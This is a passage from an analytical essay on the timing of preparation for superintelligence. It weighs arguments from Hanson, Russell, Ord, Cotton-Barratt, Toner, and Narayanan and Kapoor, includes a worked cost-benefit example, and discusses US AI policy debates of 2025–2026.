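In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on Overcoming Bias of Stuart Russell's 2019 book, the economist Robin Hanson makes a fuller case for waiting. He argues that we don't know even roughly how AI systems in the distant future will be organised. They might consist of many small services, none of which acts on a global scale. Engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures, and he sees no reason to do otherwise here. He compares early warnings about superintelligence to a warning in 1500 about nuclear weapons. In such cases, he thinks, it is usually best to collect general resources and wait to learn more.

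The recent history of AI supports him. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, so anyone designing safeguards in 2016 for the leading systems of 2026 could not have known the architecture those systems would use. Russell's book is mainly about machines that pursue a fixed objective specified by people. Language models first learn to predict text, and although developers then train them further with rewards, nobody writes down a complete objective for them. Some of Russell's analysis carries over, but a detailed plan based on it would have needed a lot of revision.

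A funder who waits can get more research done with the same initial sum. Money that earns 3% a year after inflation doubles in about 23 years, so it can then pay for twice as much research. Later researchers will also have better tools, perhaps including AI systems that can do some of the work.

### Attention for present harms

Some critics think talk of superintelligence distracts from harm AI is already doing. Ng said in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

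Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made a broader version of this argument in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They complained that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a massive scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulators to act immediately on existing companies and systems. Their argument therefore supports delaying action only on superintelligence, and most of it would apply no matter when superintelligence might arrive.

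It assumes that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in a 2025 study of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophes made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were already more worried about the immediate harms. The study measured public opinion, though, so it doesn't show whether the two concerns compete for lawmakers' time and research grants, which are more obviously limited.

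How much work on present dangers competes with work on future ones also depends on the specific measure. A law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies helps with both. Research on how to control a machine far more intelligent than people does little for someone who has lost a job to an image generator, and money spent on that research can't be spent on helping that person.

### Asteroids and warning times

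Russell replies to Ng most directly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from *Human Compatible*, the book that Hanson reviewed. Russell says that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it, because we couldn't know in advance how long a solution would take. In another example from the book, recounted in TIME, aliens email humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic out-of-office reply.

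Russell also thinks the comparison with Mars is misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He suggests a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Russell thought people should start preparing for superintelligence even though he didn't expect it soon. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Russell puts his own timeline at about eighty years, which he calls considerably more conservative than a typical AI researcher's, and says that superintelligence still needs several major breakthroughs.

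Hanson replies that an asteroid is a well-defined threat with a known date, whereas people who warn about superintelligence say only that some "thing" will "interact" with us. He expects us to know a lot more a decade beforehand. He also thinks Russell is asking for much more than he admits. Russell quotes Scott Alexander's remark that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people to start on the problem without panicking. But Russell himself proposes that the whole field give up its standard way of building machines, which would be very expensive if he had misjudged the danger.

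The asteroid example shows that a distant date alone can't justify waiting. But astronomers know what an asteroid is and have some idea of how to deflect one, so the example doesn't show that early work on AI would be useful.

Overpopulation on Mars is also safe to ignore because it would develop slowly, giving settlers generations to notice it and respond. If superintelligence also developed slowly and visibly, Ng's comparison would be a good one even if the process started soon. The comparison would fail if superintelligence came with little warning, as nuclear energy did when Fermi built a reactor nine years after Rutherford had dismissed the idea. The dispute is therefore largely about whether people would have enough warning to prepare.

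### Which work benefits from an early start

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project that some kinds of work are best done early and others late. The main reason he gives for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of AI mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy work would have helped more.

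Four considerations favour an early start:

- Changing course helps more when it happens sooner, because less effort goes in the wrong direction.
- Training and better organisation pay off for longer if people get them early.
- Some work increases the amount of work that others do later. Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement could plausibly produce a hundred extra hours.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, much as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

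He is least certain about the need for sequence, because the business examples he knew required a head start of a couple of years at most.

Ord guessed that specific research done decades ahead might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while early work on direction or growth might be worth ten times as much. If both guesses are right, an hour spent today on direction or growth could be worth a hundred times as much as an hour spent on specific research. He didn't measure either figure, and he called for more quantitative work.

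Ord's analysis brings him closer to Hanson than their conclusions suggest. Hanson wants people to collect general resources, which for this problem would include trained researchers, informed officials and money. Training researchers and informing officials takes years, so following Hanson's advice would mean starting now on the kind of work that Ord also wants done early.

Money is easier to save, but it can be lost. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how quickly philanthropists should spend, and concludes that they should probably be spending more now. One of the funders it mentions, the FTX Foundation, got its money from a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022.

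A reader of Ord's essay raised a good objection to delaying specific research. The reader argued that a movement needs interesting research to form around, because talk about research attracts people who like to talk rather than people who want to do research. Ord accepted that some early research is necessary to find out whether a risk is credible and to win academic respect for the subject.

### A worked example

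The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an 80% chance before 2100. Suppose, for simplicity, that the first 40% is spread evenly over 2026 to 2050, and the other 40% evenly over the rest of the century. Suppose also that people need 15 to 20 years to develop safety methods and build institutions that can apply them.

The second assumption is weaker. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recalls that AI governance took about ten years to grow from an idea Allan Dafoe had to explain to him into a field with hundreds of practitioners. Treaties can take longer. Chemists identified the danger to the ozone layer 13 years before governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. But a frightened enough government could move much faster.

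The table shows the chance that AGI would arrive before the preparations were complete.

| Time needed to prepare | Start in 2026 | Start in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8% | 25% |
| 15 years | 25% | 41% |
| 20 years | 33% | 45% |

If preparation takes 15 years, a ten-year delay raises the chance of being unready by 16 percentage points. Half-finished preparations would still help somewhat, so the harm from delay is less clear-cut. These dates are for AGI, and anyone who expects a long gap between AGI and superintelligence can add that gap to the time available.

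A defender of waiting would probably wait for signs that AGI was close, not for a particular year. This would leave people as ready as starting now would, provided the signs came early enough for them to finish preparing. If the signs came ten years before AGI and preparation took 15 years, people would always be five years late.

The answer would also change for someone who was sure of a late date. If AGI couldn't arrive before 2070, people could start a 20-year programme in 2050 without added risk. But the panel's answers don't support that much certainty, since they put half the probability of AGI this century before 2050.

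Being unready matters only if AGI would be dangerous without preparation and preparation would help. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if it arrives before people are ready, and preparation would halve that chance. Avoiding a 16-point rise in the chance of being unready would then reduce the risk of extinction by 0.8 points. If early work is only a tenth as useful as later work, as Ord suggested, the reduction is 0.08 points, which would still save 6.4 million lives on average in a world of eight billion people. If the programme cost a billion dollars a year for ten extra years, it would cost about $1,600 per life saved, while the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million.

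A sceptic who puts the danger of an unprepared arrival at one in ten million instead of one in ten would get a cost of $1.6 billion per life, and should oppose the programme. Sceptics and believers disagree by a much larger factor about the danger than about the date, so the danger matters more to this calculation.

### Spreading effort across dates

People who don't know when AI will arrive also have to choose which date to plan for. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared work that would help if AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it arrived in the 50 years after that. He argued that the early case deserves more attention than its probability alone would justify, because only people working now can help with it, while later generations can also work on the late case.

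His reasoning depends on diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he expects the chance of solving it to rise with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from ten researchers to twenty would then help as much as going from a thousand to two thousand, so one extra researcher matters a hundred times more in the smaller group. He compares the two kinds of work by multiplying three ratios, which he estimated by asking colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute:

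| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival to probability of late arrival | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to the early case, compared with the late case | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total effort the late case will receive, compared with the early case | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

Multiplying the medians gives about 3.3, so an extra hour on the early case was worth about three times as much, even though his colleagues thought early arrival was much less likely. But given the ranges, the product could be anywhere from about 0.12 to about 150.

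This calculation assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt also built a growth model in which it does, and in that model the late case came out about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay between the two models and recommended a portfolio of efforts aimed at different dates.

His first ratio is now out of date. In the worked example, AGI has a 33% chance of arriving in the next 20 years and about a 44% chance in the 50 years after that, which makes the ratio 0.77. With his other medians unchanged, work on the early case would be more than eleven times as valuable in the direct calculation and more than twice as valuable in the growth model. Those medians are probably out of date too, because many more people now work on AI safety and much of their work is for early arrival, which reduces the value of adding to it.

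Cotton-Barratt also noticed a social reason why people may neglect the early case. If something has a 1% chance of happening soon, people who prepare for it will look foolish 99% of the time, and when it doesn't happen, the chance will seem to have been zero. He worried, too, that if many people sound overconfident that AI is coming soon and it doesn't arrive when they predicted, it could be harder to get attention for the more likely late case.

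### How short "long" timelines have become

People who argued for waiting used to have longer delays in mind. Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought very advanced AI might arrive in 10 or 20 years and wanted to start preparing because preparation could take decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would arrive within 30 years and thought preparing would waste time. In 2016, one advocate of preparation wrote 8,500 words defending the claim that there was a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036.

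Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks this was a sensible debate but that people's positions have since changed. Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which would once have counted as a short timeline. Ord cites Ege Erdil, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Someone who used to say that preparation would make sense if AI were 20 years away can't use Erdil's forecast as a reason to do nothing.

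Toner is describing people who follow AI closely. One reader replied that a room of computational physicists had recently laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon take their jobs, and one of them answered, "not in our lifetimes". Many of the LEAP experts still expect to wait more than 20 years. The shift in opinion doesn't prove that the new dates are right, but because of it, people can no longer assume that "long" means long enough to prepare.

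### A slow view that recommends action now

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. They reject most planning for superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as people usually conceive it, but they don't recommend waiting. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt the products. Even if researchers invent new methods quickly, organisations have to change how they work to use them, and safety rules slow their use in places such as hospitals. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, partly because owners had to redesign their factories.

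Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather better evidence and to make society more resilient, meaning better able to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They list "no regret" policies, which would help whether their view is right or wrong:

- Protection for the free press and other foundations of democracy
- More technical expertise in government
- Funding for research on AI risks
- Early warning systems and defences against risks that people have already identified
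- Rules that make companies report harmful incidents and protect whistleblowers

They also favour open models and competition between AI developers, though they admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise policymakers to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

They oppose policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring a licence to build it. They argue that the technical knowledge is already too widespread for such limits to work, and that relying on a few models creates single points of failure. In her newsletter, *Rising Tide* (2025), Toner also argues against trying to prevent misuse by stopping the spread of AI. She recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between when the most advanced models gain a dangerous ability and when nearly everyone can get it.

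Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the worked example's calculation of dollars per life. They argue that no set of similar past events and no precise theory supports a figure like 10%, so estimates of AI risk are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. They add that a government needs better grounds than this to limit people's freedom. This is a stronger argument against a ban or a licence than against a research grant, because a mistaken grant wastes money, while a mistaken ban also stops people from doing something they had a right to do. The argument also counts against anyone who uses a tiny risk estimate to justify doing nothing.

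Their advice on superintelligence itself does resemble waiting. They say people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but not for electricity or computers. Similarly, they expect we will be better able to prepare for whatever follows advanced AI once we have advanced AI. That is reasonable if they are right that there will be no sudden takeoff. They also think risks come mainly from using AI, not from developing it. But slow adoption would give little protection against a system that got out of control in a laboratory before any customer had used it.

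Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that by "normal" they didn't mean adapting to AI would be trivial. In his World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan is fairly optimistic about preparations for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

### The timeline objection in Washington

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic objected in the *New York Times* that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill without noticing the clause, said nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

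The clause's supporters mostly complained about a patchwork of state laws, so they weren't necessarily claiming that advanced AI was far off. But the clause would be safe only if nothing serious happened for ten years, or if Congress could act in time when something did. Greene's argument relied only on doubt about other people's forecasts.

OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and many people found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his reasons. He said doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. Sriram Krishnan, another White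 House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and had effectively been proved wrong.

Sacks's observations were mostly accurate, but they don't show that AGI is far away, because companies can be close competitors whether progress is fast or slow. The people he was criticising expected one company to pull ahead only after AI could do most AI research by itself, which it couldn't do in 2025, so they would also have predicted close competition before then. Sacks was more careful than his opening line suggests. He acknowledged strong improvement, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

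Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warned at the time that conversations about preparing for transformative AI would seem less urgent to policymakers, although progress was still rapid. It blamed OpenAI for giving the name GPT-5 to a model that wasn't a big enough step up. METR's estimates support the point about rapid progress, since the best model six months later had about four times GPT-5's time horizon. A product's name and reception are weak evidence about a date decades away, but they seem to have affected the debate more than the measurements did.

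Predicting an early date can also weaken the case for preparing. In January 2025 Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and a month later he said it would almost certainly come by 2030. Forecasts like these can get officials to pay attention, but officials who prepare only because of a date have a reason to stop if it passes without such AI arriving.

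By 2026 Sacks was relying more on the drawbacks of caution. In January he equated calls for more safety infrastructure with deliberately giving up the race for AI dominance, according to Fortune (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI is overhyped. If superintelligence is decades away, a few months of safety testing can hardly decide who gets it first. A country might still want to hurry to win the market for ordinary AI products, but that is a commercial reason, which officials can weigh against safety as they do in other industries.

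In August, David Sacks accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

### Plans for both early and late arrival

Ord returned to the subject in 2026 and argued against planning for any single date. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He compares officials who pick whichever plausible date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also doubts that officials can wait for the uncertainty to clear, because he expects it to last until transformative AI is upon us.

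Even forecasters who expect transformative AI soon are very uncertain about the date. Ord divides one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts by presidential term and gets a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. On these figures, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of having the wrong plan.

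Plans that assume superintelligence will come early can do harm if it comes late. Ord's example is the American controls on chip exports, which the White House designed with short timelines in mind. The controls may slow China down if transformative AI comes soon. By 2035, though, China would have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and it could end up ahead.

Slow projects are often worth starting even if transformative AI might arrive before they have an effect. Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five. The chance of being too late therefore reduces the expected value of writing one by only about 20%. The same reasoning applies to training researchers or founding an institute, although a project that takes 20 years would lose more of its expected value.

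Ord thinks governments and academics prepare too little for superintelligence arriving early, while specialists in AI risk may now prepare too little for it arriving late. Some of his readers disagree about the specialists, arguing that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people will have worked on the risks by then, and that it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one. Both could be right about different people, since if superintelligence arrives early, a safety researcher who can test today's models has more to offer than a student who needs six years of training.

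Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies would be useful whether superintelligence is near or distant. A government with its own technical experts can test a dangerous model next year and notice in 2040 that an old rule no longer fits. Incident reports help people fix current products and learn how failures change as systems improve. Neither policy requires knowing what a superintelligence would look like, so Hanson's objection to early work has little force against them.

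More expensive or coercive measures are harder to justify so far ahead. Governments could draft them now and agree in advance on what evidence would bring them into force, such as an independent finding that AI systems were doing most of a company's research without human help. A sceptic who is confident that this is decades away would give up little by accepting such a rule, since he would not expect it to apply until then. The rule would have to take effect early enough for the measures to work, so its drafters would need to estimate how long the measures take to put in place.
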